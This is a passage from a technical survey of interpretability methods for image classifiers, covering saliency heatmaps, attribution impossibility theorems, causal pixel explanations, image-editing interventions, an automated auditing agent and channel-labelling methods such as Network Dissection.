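The table gives the range of average scores over the three tasks. The gradient group contains plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. The paper's rule of thumb is that 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high.

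| Measure | Tag, gradient group | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, gradient group | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Cause for concern | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
| False alarm | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |

When an image contained the tag, the heatmaps of the spurious networks marked it fairly well. When the background was blurred, they mostly failed to mark the blur. Guided Backpropagation, which did badly in the 2018 tests, located the tag best.

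The heatmaps of normal networks also marked the tag. On the dog photographs, their similarity to the ideal tag heatmap was 0.73 to 0.81, depending on the method, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for the spurious networks. A bright tag on such a heatmap is therefore almost no evidence that the network relies on the tag.

The results for images without the cue are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can't reliably reveal an unknown cue. But for the gradient group, the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks did differ, with a similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.4, which is weak by the paper's own rule. To judge whether that difference is meaningful, we would need to know how much the heatmaps of two normal networks differ. The engineer also has only one network, and would have to recognise that a heatmap is odd without a normal network's heatmap to compare it with.

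A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, tested whether people could notice a defect they didn't suspect. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues but not the others. Participants saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one kind of explanation: SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, or the training images that most influenced a prediction. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user has chosen. The table shows the median ratings.

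| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject the spurious network. Without a warning, heatmaps lowered the spurious network's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal network's at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided developer might still release the network.

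The other two kinds of explanation have the same weakness as heatmaps. TCAV exposed the tag and the stripes when a user thought to test them as concepts, but it missed the blur even when the user tested for it. The list of influential training images filled with tagged images when the test image had a tag, so to find the defect, the user had to pick a tagged test image and notice what the results had in common.

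This doesn't conflict with the discovery of the horse watermark, because the cause-for-concern measure uses images that lack the cue, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues examined photographs that contained it. An engineer has a similar chance of finding a defect if her images contain the cue and a heatmap can single it out, which is possible for a tag but not for a blurred background.

### Information that people cannot see

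Within months, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied with *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, in which they replaced the human user with a second classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They made heatmaps with Integrated Gradients for 70 networks of each kind and trained the second classifier to identify which kind had produced each heatmap. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy on heatmaps from the remaining 60 networks, with 0.5 expected from chance.

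The planted cues were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. On the dataset of flat shapes, the heatmaps scored 0.80 for the square, 0.83 for the stripe and 0.72 for the noise. On the dataset of three-dimensional scenes, they scored between 0.99 and 1.00. The harder cases are images that don't contain the cue and don't belong to the class it was paired with in training. For these, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 on the flat shapes but were still at least 0.98 on the scenes, although a person looking at the heatmaps would see no obvious sign of a defect.

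Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier measures. They built one set of "ideal" heatmaps, which marked a planted stripe whenever they should, and another set of pure noise. The known-cue measure gave 1.00 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.97 for the noise, and the other two measures barely distinguished them either. The second classifier scored 0.82 on the ideal heatmaps and 0.51 on the noise.

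Noise gets a high similarity here, whereas Binder and colleagues found that it gets a low one, probably because of the constant C in the formula for SSIM. If the values in a heatmap vary little compared with C, the constant dominates the fraction and pushes it towards 1. SSIM scores are therefore not comparable between studies that scale their heatmaps differently.

The 2022 results and the reply can both be right, because the second classifier had labelled examples and the engineer has none. The classifier learned from 140 networks whose defects were known, and all the spurious ones relied on the same cue. It could therefore pick up any consistent difference between the two groups, however faint, without identifying the cue. The engineer has only one network and must inspect its heatmaps by eye. The low similarities in the gradient group already suggested that the heatmaps differ, and the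 reply confirms that on simple images the difference can be consistent enough for a machine to learn.

Someone could try to turn this into a practical detector by planting many kinds of cue in many networks and training a classifier on the heatmaps. The results don't indicate whether it would recognise a cue missing from its training, because each classifier in the experiment was tested on new networks but only with the kind of cue it was trained on.

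### A theorem about what attributions leave open

Looking more carefully at a heatmap would not solve every problem, because some information about the network never reaches it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods with two properties that many researchers consider desirable. A method is complete if its importance scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the same score as it would if its own term were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

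Suppose a user wants to know whether the class score would change if one pixel became a little brighter or darker. She may use any fixed rule to decide this from the importance scores. Let *p* be the probability that the rule gives the right answer for a network that is sensitive to the pixel, and *q* the same for one that is not, each taken for the network on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

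p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin, which is right half the time for either kind of network, already achieves p + q = 1.

The argument is easiest to follow with a single pixel. Its brightness is 0.8 and the baseline is black, or 0. Completeness then fixes the pixel's importance as f(0.8) − f(0), where f is the class score, so the importance depends on the score at two points and on nothing in between. Now compare three networks that all give a score of 3 at 0.8:

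| Network | Behaviour near 0.8 | Score at 0 | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | flat | 3 | 0 |
| B | steep | 3 | 0 |
| C | flat | −2 | 5 |

Networks A and B have the same importance score, although only B reacts to a small change in the pixel. Networks A and C behave identically near 0.8 but have different scores. Similarly, the general proof takes any behaviour near the image and any importance score, and constructs a network that has both by changing the function somewhere between the image and the baseline. Linearity extends the argument to images with many pixels, because it lets the proof use networks in which only one pixel matters.

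The theorem is only about the worst case in a rich family of functions, and training may never produce the awkward networks that the proof constructs. The proof needs functions that can bend, so it doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. It also doesn't cover methods that lack one of the two properties. For a small enough change to a pixel, the plain gradient answers the question correctly, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP still have no such guarantee. The importance scores aren't wrong either. The 5 in the table is exactly how much network C's score rises between black and 0.8, although the user wanted to know something else.

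To see whether the problem occurs in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks on three collections of small images. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of the brightness range and tested whether the importance scores predicted which changes would affect the output most. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did little better than random guessing, and so did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, to which the theorem doesn't apply. These results may not carry over to spurious cues such as tags and watermarks, which cover many pixels, because a method could be poor at ranking single pixels but good at finding regions. The theorem, however, does extend to groups of features.

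As an alternative, the paper suggests changing the feature many times and watching the output directly. Assume that the output changes by at most L times the change in the feature. If a user tries *n* random changes of size up to δ and looks for an effect of at least ε, she will detect a sensitive network with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and will never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs of the network detect the effect of one pixel about 92% of the time. For ten pixels, the paper puts the cost of a similar result at roughly 20,000 runs. The cost rises exponentially with the number of pixels, so the user needs to know where to look, and this brings back the problem of the unknown cue.

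### Marks on parts the network cannot see

Grad-CAM passed the 2018 sanity checks, and the theorem doesn't cover it, but it has a different fault. Taimeskhanov and colleagues demonstrated it with a network whose class scores don't depend on the bottom of the image. Their version of VGG16, a 16-layer VGG network, has 14 rows in its last feature maps. They permanently set to zero every weight that connects the lowest nine rows to the next layer. The upper rows still receive some information from further down, because each cell depends on a wide area of pixels, but the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows can't affect any class score. The modified network still ranked the correct class first for 66.5% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 71.5% without the modification.

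The team then prepared images with two objects of the same class, one above the other, so that the lower one fell in the invisible strip. For each heatmap, they took the square root of the summed squared values in the strip and expressed it as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole heatmap. The correct score is zero, while a completely even heatmap would score about 49 because the strip covers 24% of the image.

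Grad-CAM scored about 22 and Ablation-CAM about 21. Eigen-CAM scored between 52 and 56, worse than an even heatmap. Of the eight methods, only HiResCAM scored zero.

The fault comes from giving each channel a single weight. For example, a channel that responds to dogs' heads might have a positive gradient in the upper rows, where the network uses it, and a gradient of zero in the lower rows. Grad-CAM averages these gradients and applies the positive average to the whole map, so it also highlights the lower dog's head. HiResCAM multiplies each value by the gradient at its own position, which is zero in the lower rows.

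This error can occur in networks such as VGG, whose later layers treat positions differently, or when somebody applies Grad-CAM to a layer before the last convolutional one. In either case, the heatmap could show a tag or watermark as a cause of a decision even though the network has no access to it. The error can't occur in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, because average pooling makes one weight per channel enough.

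### Prominent features attract importance

In the 2022 study, heatmaps of normal networks marked the tag. To find out why, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used a controlled version of the horse watermark in *Feature salience*. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each of three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark, so it helped predict the label. In the second, half of each class had the watermark, so it gave no information about the label. The third had no watermarks.

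The first group learned the shortcut. Its AUC was 0.92 on new images with the same pattern and 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common in both classes. The second group scored about 0.89 on both sets of images.

The researchers then made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and produced heatmaps with five methods: Integrated Gradients, a version of SHAP, Deconvolution and two versions of LRP. They divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 for images with the watermark and about 1 for images without it, whichever version of the collection the network had trained on. If heatmaps reflected what a network had learned, the ratio should have been much higher for the first group of networks than for the second.

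Across all networks, whether the test image contained the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. That difference was in the expected direction, but it is far too small to help someone looking at a single heatmap. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without any watermarks.

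A further experiment reversed how colours were stored, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures and the classification accuracy stayed essentially the same. But SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the bright watermark less importance than the same area without a watermark, and Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal in two of the three groups. This fits the formula for Integrated Gradients, because a bright watermark is far from the usual baseline of zero under the normal encoding and close to it under the reversed one. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the watermark more importance, which suggests they respond more to its sharp edges.

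The team found a similar pattern when they changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Every method except Deconvolution assigned more importance to lightness in brighter images, even in networks for which brightness had never been a cue.

Clark and colleagues conclude that a feature's visual prominence affects its importance score much more than the information it carries about the task. Their evidence supports this well for the watermark, but they tested only one kind of convolutional network and used each method's default settings. They also took absolute values of the scores, which discards the signs. In the 2018 test with randomised weights, the signs were the part of Integrated Gradients that changed most, so signed heatmaps might separate the groups better.

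The heatmaps may still reflect what influences the network, since a feature can affect a network's output without carrying any information about the class. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on plain photographs and 0.87 when half of the photographs carried the watermark, so the unfamiliar mark worsened their performance. A heatmap that highlights the watermark may therefore reflect its real influence and still mislead a person who is searching for a shortcut. Measuring how much each network's class score changes when the watermark is removed would show whether the heatmaps reflect such an influence.

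One detail of the original horse case does not fit the prominence explanation. The watermark was equally visible to both of Lapuschkin and colleagues' models, but only the Fisher vector model's heatmap marked it. However, this comparison used a single photograph and two models that worked in very different ways. Clark and colleagues compared networks of the same design, and the heatmaps looked much the same whether or not a network had learned the shortcut.

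## Can altering the image show what caused a prediction?

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited photographs to test whether a watermark was causing a classifier to predict "horse". Later researchers turned such tests into general methods. The tester needs to see only the classifier's outputs, not its weights or channels.

### Which pixels are enough for the label?

Occlusion and LIME hide parts of an image, but neither defines when a region counts as a cause. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) takes its definitions from actual causality, a theory of what it means for one particular event to cause another. Each pixel is either on, with its original value, or off, with a fixed masking value such as zero.

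- A sufficient set of pixels produces the original label when all other pixels are off.
- A necessary set changes the label when its pixels are off and all others are on.
- A complete set does both.

Each set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would pass the same test. If either of a dog's ears is enough for the label, each ear is a sufficient set. The necessary set contains both ears, because removing only one does not change the label.

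A sufficient set of pixels can stop producing the label when more of the photograph becomes visible. A ResNet-50 labelled a photograph "ladybug", and Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that produced the same label on its own. Turning on at most 20 more pixels changed the label to "eft", a young newt, but showing the full photograph changed it back to "ladybug".

Turning off a complete set reveals which label the rest of the image supports. For the ladybug, it was "leaf beetle". For a colobus monkey, it was "guenon", another monkey. The missing pixels lay around the muzzle, so the network apparently used the muzzle to tell the two apart. The method also works on errors, such as a photograph that MobileNet, a small convolutional network, wrongly labelled "ox". Without the complete set, the label became "moped". The set shows which pixels produced the wrong label, but not why the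 network classified them as an ox.

Finding exact sets can take impossibly long, so Kelly and Chockler approximate them with ReX, a tool that Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the image into four parts, run the classifier with every combination of parts masked, and keep the combinations that preserve the label.
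2. Give each part a degree of responsibility. As *You Only Explain Once* (2023) explains, a part that is sufficient alone gets 1, and if the smallest sufficient combination has five parts, each of them gets 1/5.
3. Divide the parts in the successful combinations further and repeat. Then start again from other random divisions, and rank all pixels by their responsibility.
4. Following this ranking, turn pixels on in a blank image and turn the same pixels off in the original. Stop when the first image has the label and the second has lost it.

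This took about 6 seconds per image for ResNet-50 and 16 for a small Swin transformer. The sufficient sets averaged 4% of the image. When Kelly and Chockler ranked the pixels by LIME scores instead, the sets averaged 14%, so they contained more unnecessary pixels. With Grad-CAM scores, the sets averaged about 5% of the image for ResNet-50 but 61% for the transformer.

A sufficient set preserves the label, but not necessarily the classifier's confidence. For one photograph of a washbasin, ResNet-50 gave its label a probability of 0.6 from the full image but only 0.04 from the sufficient set alone. That was still higher than the probability of any other class. Matching the original probability required 82% of that image, compared with an average of about 53% across images.

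The results also depend on the masking value. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) acknowledges that virtually every masked image ReX creates is unlike the images the network was trained on. A set of pixels is therefore sufficient against a particular blank background, and a different background might give a different set. Even an exact set doesn't show which feature the network uses. If the set covers a dog's head, the network may be using the shape of the head or the colour of the fur.

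### Changing one property step by step

To separate such possibilities, Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, presented at a 2026 conference, change one property of a photograph and leave the rest alone. They give an image-editing model an instruction such as "change the fur color to black". A setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly the editor follows it, so raising the scale in small steps produces a series of pictures in which a light dog gradually turns dark. The classifier processes each picture, and the effect of the property is

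score = average over the series of |slope of the classifier's output|

A score of 0.01 means that the output, here the probability of "cat", changes by an average of one percentage point per step. Taking the absolute value matters because effects can reverse. For example, grey hair might raise an age classifier's estimate for a young person, while platinum blond hair might not.

Random fluctuations also produce a high score, so the researchers test whether the output follows the order of the edits. They shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and recalculate the score each time. If the output changes smoothly as the fur darkens, neighbouring values are close together, and shuffling makes the jumps between them much larger. The result counts as significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffles produce a score like the original.

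For their main experiment, Penzel and Denzler trained three small convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs. One learned from ordinary photographs, one from dark cats and light dogs, and one from light cats and dark dogs. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the network trained on dark cats and light dogs correctly labelled 93.9% of new images with the same pattern, but only 45.8% of images with the opposite pattern. The table shows what happened when Penzel and Denzler darkened either the fur or the background in a photograph of a light dog.

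| Training images | Fur score | Label changed | Background score | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0099 | no | 0.00060 | no |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | yes | 0.00006 | no |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | yes | 0.00013 | no |

The edit shows that fur colour decided the label for both biased networks, and that the background hardly mattered. But the fur score barely distinguishes them from the ordinary network, whose output also moved towards "cat" as the dog darkened. The difference was clearer when the team lightened the fur of all the dark cats in the test set. The average scores were 0.0015 for the ordinary network and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones. The significance test shows whether an effect is systematic, however small. It doesn't help to distinguish the networks, because all six results in the table passed it, including the background score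 of 0.00006.

Penzel and Denzler also used the score to predict whether an edit would change the label. For the biased networks, these predictions were correct 84% and 82% of the time, while predictions based on changes in the heatmaps from six attribution methods were correct 57% to 68% of the time. The comparison favours the score because it is calculated from the same outputs whose change it is used to predict.

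The method doesn't require an image generator. In a collection of skin photographs, colourful patches appear beside harmless moles, so a network may learn that a patch means "healthy". The team blended such patches into photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, making them gradually more opaque. For a ResNet-18 trained on images with this bias, the score was 0.0053, compared with 0.0006 for one trained without patches, and on average the biased network changed its answer from melanoma to harmless. In another test, the team photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus from all sides on a turntable. CLIP matched the pictures to the right descriptions best when the animals stood sideways and worst when they faced towards or away from the camera.

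### An agent that chooses what to test

To run these experiments, a tester must already suspect that fur colour or patches matter. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) also tried to automate the choice of which properties to test. Their agent, SAIA, is a language model that can run the classifier, generate pictures from text, edit pictures and retrieve the real photographs with the highest scores. It proposes properties that might affect the score, writes code to test them, and revises its list until it reaches a conclusion.

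The agent then tests this conclusion on new pictures. Another copy of the language model describes ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low, and an image generator produces them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, the agent studies the exceptions and begins another round. In one run, it first concluded that a teddy bear detector gave higher scores in educational settings. Among the new pictures, the highest scores went to bears that a child was playing with, so the agent changed its hypothesis. It can run up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

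To test the agent, Li and colleagues built 130 models with known dependencies. There were 18 types of dependency, such as the colour or material of an object, its surroundings, or the age or gender of the person using it. Each model combines an object detector with a rule that lowers the score when the chosen property is absent. A bird detector, for example, might score birds lower when there is no beach. They mainly measured how often the agent's conclusion correctly predicted whether a generated picture would score high or low.

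This accuracy rose over successive rounds of self-reflection. It ended above that of MAIA, an earlier agent that stops at its first conclusion, and above the best of ten separate runs of such an agent, so the advantage doesn't come only from making more attempts. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the planted dependency. For strong dependencies, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description over the alternatives 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

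Self-reflection made a larger difference when two properties mattered. Five models gave a high score only when both properties were present, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both properties in four of these models, and MAIA found both in none. Five other models gave a high score when either property was present, and SAIA found both in only one of them. In these models, removing one property from a picture has little effect if the other remains. Li and colleagues also suspect that the agent stops looking once it has found one property. Ten models are too few for reliable percentages. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and a current language model might do better.

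The planted dependencies are also simpler than those a network learns from data, because each is a single rule that applies to every image. SAIA's findings about existing models are therefore important evidence. According to these findings, CLIP recognises teachers partly by classrooms and scientists by traditional laboratories. The findings also include that YOLOv8, which detects objects in road scenes, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and detects cyclists better from behind or at an angle. Li and colleagues checked these conclusions on real photographs. The table gives the average score with and without each property.

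| Target | Generated images, with / without | Real images, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Scientist (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Wine glass (CLIP) | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Cyclist (YOLOv8) | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| Pedestrian (YOLOv8) | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All the differences go in the predicted direction, which Li and colleagues regard as strong support. But for the teacher and the wine glass, the difference in real photographs is very small. The pedestrian result is striking but not conclusive, because real photographs with and without crosswalks differ in other ways. For example, people on a crosswalk may be closer to the camera. A stricter test would remove the crosswalk from a photograph and leave the pedestrian unchanged.

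### When an edit changes more than it should

The main objection to all these experiments is that the edit may alter something besides the intended property, and that this side effect may be what changes the output. Penzel and Denzler ran into this when they asked their image editor to change the background and keep the fur the same. In one case it mostly changed the animal, and in another it replaced the animal. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in face editing, where a method that pushes a photograph straight towards the classifier's other label changed hair colour, gender and makeup in a single edit. The paper proposes moving along one learned direction at a time instead.

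An edit to one property can legitimately change another. For example, an edit that makes a person older should probably also turn some hair grey. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) therefore makes its edits follow a causal graph, a diagram of which properties influence which others. The hair should change if the tester wants to know how the classifier would treat the same person thirty years later, but not if the tester wants to know whether the classifier uses wrinkles.

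The simplest control is to look at the edited images and discard the bad ones. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) does this using a guideline that covers ten facial attributes and specifies what an edit of a person's apparent sex may change. Adversarial examples show that an invisible pattern can change a classifier's prediction, so inspection can't catch every bad edit. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* notes that six of its quality measures would miss such a pattern if it also fooled the other networks used in the evaluation.

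Another control is to give the same edited pictures to a network without the suspected dependency. In the cats-and-dogs experiment, a general flaw in the editing, such as a blurred face, should also have disturbed the ordinary network, but that network kept the right label while both biased ones changed theirs. Its output did shift, but this may be a real effect of fur colour, since it was slightly more accurate on dark cats and light dogs than on light cats and dark dogs. DeGrave and colleagues used a different kind of control, swapping random patches between X-rays.

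A tester can also edit images without the generator. After the failed background edits, Penzel and Denzler used a fixed formula to darken or brighten the pixels near the edges of each photograph. These edits still weren't always clean, because some animals extended into the altered area, and the ordinary network then misclassified several dogs as cats.

In tests of SAIA, Li and colleagues deliberately impaired the image generator. They replaced half of the agent's instructions to it with blank text, so the pictures were unrelated to the experiment, and the agent noticed the problem in 80% of these trials. They also made the generator favour men or women while the agent tested a tie detector that relied on a man being present. The agent always found this dependency, but it needed more rounds when the generator favoured men, because the generator's bias then matched the detector's.

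Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object to generators more generally in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, because using a generator means explaining one opaque model with another. Their alternative starts with a scan that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar scan that it labels diseased. ReX identifies the pixels responsible for the "diseased" label. The method then shifts the values in a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels, enlarging the rectangle if necessary, until the label changes.

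On brain scans, 85% of attempts changed the label within a chosen limit on visual difference, and the edited scans stayed closer to the originals than those from two generative methods. Because the method searches for any small change that works, the result does not have to look like a tumour. Kelly and colleagues consider this useful for an audit because it exposes a classifier that reports disease after a medically meaningless change. But a change that would alter the label may not show why the classifier gave the original label.

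### Estimating the effects of a camera without editing

Changing one property at a time is especially artificial for imaging conditions. In dim light, a camera may use a longer exposure, a wider aperture and a higher sensitivity to light, so the photograph can have motion blur, a shallow zone of focus and noise together. ImageNet-C applies its corruptions separately. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, estimate each condition's contribution from photographs in which the conditions occur together.

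The auditor first draws a causal graph in which, for example, an arrow leads from lighting to exposure. The effect of a condition V on the classifier's accuracy M is

effect = E[M | do(V = new value)] − E[M | do(V = old value)]

Here E means the average, and "do" refers to an imaginary collection in which every photograph was taken with V at the stated value. This differs from comparing the long exposures in a real collection with the short ones, because the long exposures mostly come from dark scenes. The graph identifies the conditions *w*, such as lighting, that would distort the comparison. The auditor then fits a statistical model μ that predicts from *w* and V whether the classifier will be right, and calculates

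estimated effect = average over all photographs of [μ(*w*, new value) − μ(*w*, old value)]

This amounts to comparing exposures in similar light. It requires a plausible causal graph without loops and a record of every important condition. The collection must also contain both short and long exposures in similar light, or the model has to extrapolate.

To check the estimates against the true effects, Drenkow and colleagues simulated ten sets of conditions. In each, a random graph determined how five corruptions influenced one another, and the team applied these corruptions to ImageNet photographs. They could then set one corruption directly and measure the change in accuracy. For ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and the transformer Swin-B, the estimates were off by less than one percentage point on average.

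The effect of each corruption depended heavily on which others were present. Impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over an image, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 29.1 points when it was the only corruption, but by only 7.0 and 12.4 points in two of the simulated mixtures. One likely reason is that the other corruptions had already caused many of the errors. Testing corruptions in isolation can therefore be a poor guide to which ones matter most in practice.

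Drenkow and colleagues also tested the method with incorrect graphs. Leaving out up to four arrows increased the average error by about 0.4 points, and adding false arrows made almost no difference. They did not test the more serious mistake of leaving a whole condition out of the records. Their simulation assigned corruptions regardless of what a photograph showed. In real collections, night-time pictures often show different things from daytime ones, and unless the records include this difference, the audit could attribute errors to darkness when they come from the subject. The team could not test the method on real photographs because public collections usually omit the camera settings.

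### From the image to the channels

A successful edit shows that a property affects the output, but not where in the network the dependence arises. In one of the biased cat-and-dog networks, a single channel might respond to dark fur and have a large weight for "cat". In the other, hundreds of channels might each combine a little colour with the shape of an ear or muzzle. Both networks would change their label as the fur darkened, and even a long series of edited photographs might not reveal the difference. The difference matters for repair, because ablating a single channel could remove the dependence only in the first network.

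Penzel and Denzler edit images partly because people can inspect an edited photograph. A change to a unit inside a network is harder to interpret, since one unit often responds to several properties at once. Editing images also lets them test a property that the network has never learned to represent. Finding where in the network a prediction depends on a property requires working with the channels themselves, which means giving up these advantages.

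## What can be learned from what channels respond to?

The simplest way to study a channel is to record its values on many images and look for what the images with high values have in common. The shared feature becomes the channel's label, such as "dog collar" or "water". Researchers use these labels to describe networks and to look for conditions under which a network fails.

### Images that activate a channel

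A common first step is to rank a collection of images by the channel's average value and inspect the top few. These images often share more than one thing. Singla and colleagues, who linked ridgeback errors to missing collars, describe a channel whose top images all contained sky, water and ground. They enlarged the channel's 7×7 map and laid it over the photographs, which showed that the channel responded to the ground. For another channel, the map marked a monkey's body in one photograph, its tail in another and its face in a third. They then altered the photographs' pixels to raise the channel's value, which exaggerated the limbs and tail.

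The same procedure can start from random noise instead of a photograph:

synthetic image = the image that maximises the channel's average value

A computer searches for this image in small steps, each time shifting the pixels in the direction that raises the channel's value. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) explains that, without further restrictions, the result is often a fine-grained pattern like those in adversarial examples. The usual remedy is to rotate, rescale or crop the image slightly after each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.

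Photographs may not show whether a channel responds to dogs' eyes or dogs' faces, because the two nearly always appear together. A synthetic image could contain only eyes, so it might be better evidence. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people learn more from synthetic images than from photographs. They took photographs that strongly activated a channel in an early version of Inception and made two copies of each, with a square patch covering a different place in each copy. In one copy the patch lowered the channel's value as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants saw nine reference images for the channel and chose the copy they thought activated it more. Each group of 50 crowd workers saw only one kind of reference image, while two of the researchers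 also did the task with every kind.

| Reference images | Crowd workers correct | Researchers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Natural photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible would score 63%, without any information about the channel. The reference images therefore helped a little, and synthetic images helped no more than photographs.

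Accuracy varied greatly between channels, and one that apparently responded to yellow-and-black patterns was easy to predict. The task may understate what people understand. A patch of fixed size can't cover a feature exactly, and the two copies sometimes activated the channel almost equally. Still, participants were wrong about a third of the time on a simple question about how an image affects a channel. The experiment did not test how the channel affects the label.

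### Overlap with named concepts

Looking at images is too slow for networks with thousands of channels. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling with a collection of images in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials and named scenes and textures. With colours added automatically, this gave 1,197 concepts. The method has three steps:

1. For each channel, find the threshold that its values exceed at only 0.5% of positions across all images.
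2. Enlarge the channel's maps to the size of the images and mark every pixel where the value reaches the threshold.
3. Compare the marked pixels M with the annotated pixels L of each concept, using their intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (total pixels in both M and L) / (total pixels in M, L or both)

The totals cover all images with annotations of the relevant type. The channel gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04.

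That cutoff is lenient. If M and L are equally large, an IoU of 0.04 means that they share less than 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues show channels that score much higher, such as a "train" channel in ResNet-152 with an IoU of 0.293, which would correspond to about 45% shared pixels, and a "plant" channel with 0.126. But a low score does not always mean that a channel is inaccurate. If a concept fills 5% of the pixels and the channel marks 0.5%, all of them inside the concept, the IoU is only 0.1.

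To check the labels, the team showed people 15 strongly activating image regions per channel and asked whether a phrase described most of them. The test used an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and included only channels whose descriptions people had already agreed on. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because the collection had few names for simple patterns. The method can only choose labels from the collection, and it chose "crosswalk" for one channel that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

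Bau and colleagues also tested whether mixtures of channels match concepts as well as individual channels do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new channel was a weighted sum of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. A later layer could reverse the rotation exactly, so the network could make the same decisions with either set of channels. The result supports studying single channels, at least in this network. It also means that two networks can behave identically even if one has many channels with clear labels and the other has few.

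Some channels respond to several unrelated things, so a later method, *Compositional Explanations*, combines concepts into labels such as "cat OR dog". *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes an extension that divides a channel's values into five ranges and labels each range separately, because a channel's strongest responses may have a different pattern from its moderate ones.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

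*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes its own descriptions instead of choosing from a fixed list. For each channel, it collects the 15 images that activate it most and marks the regions where the channel's value is in its top 1%. MILAN then looks for the description *d* that is most informative about this set of regions E, measured by pointwise mutual information:

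PMI(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

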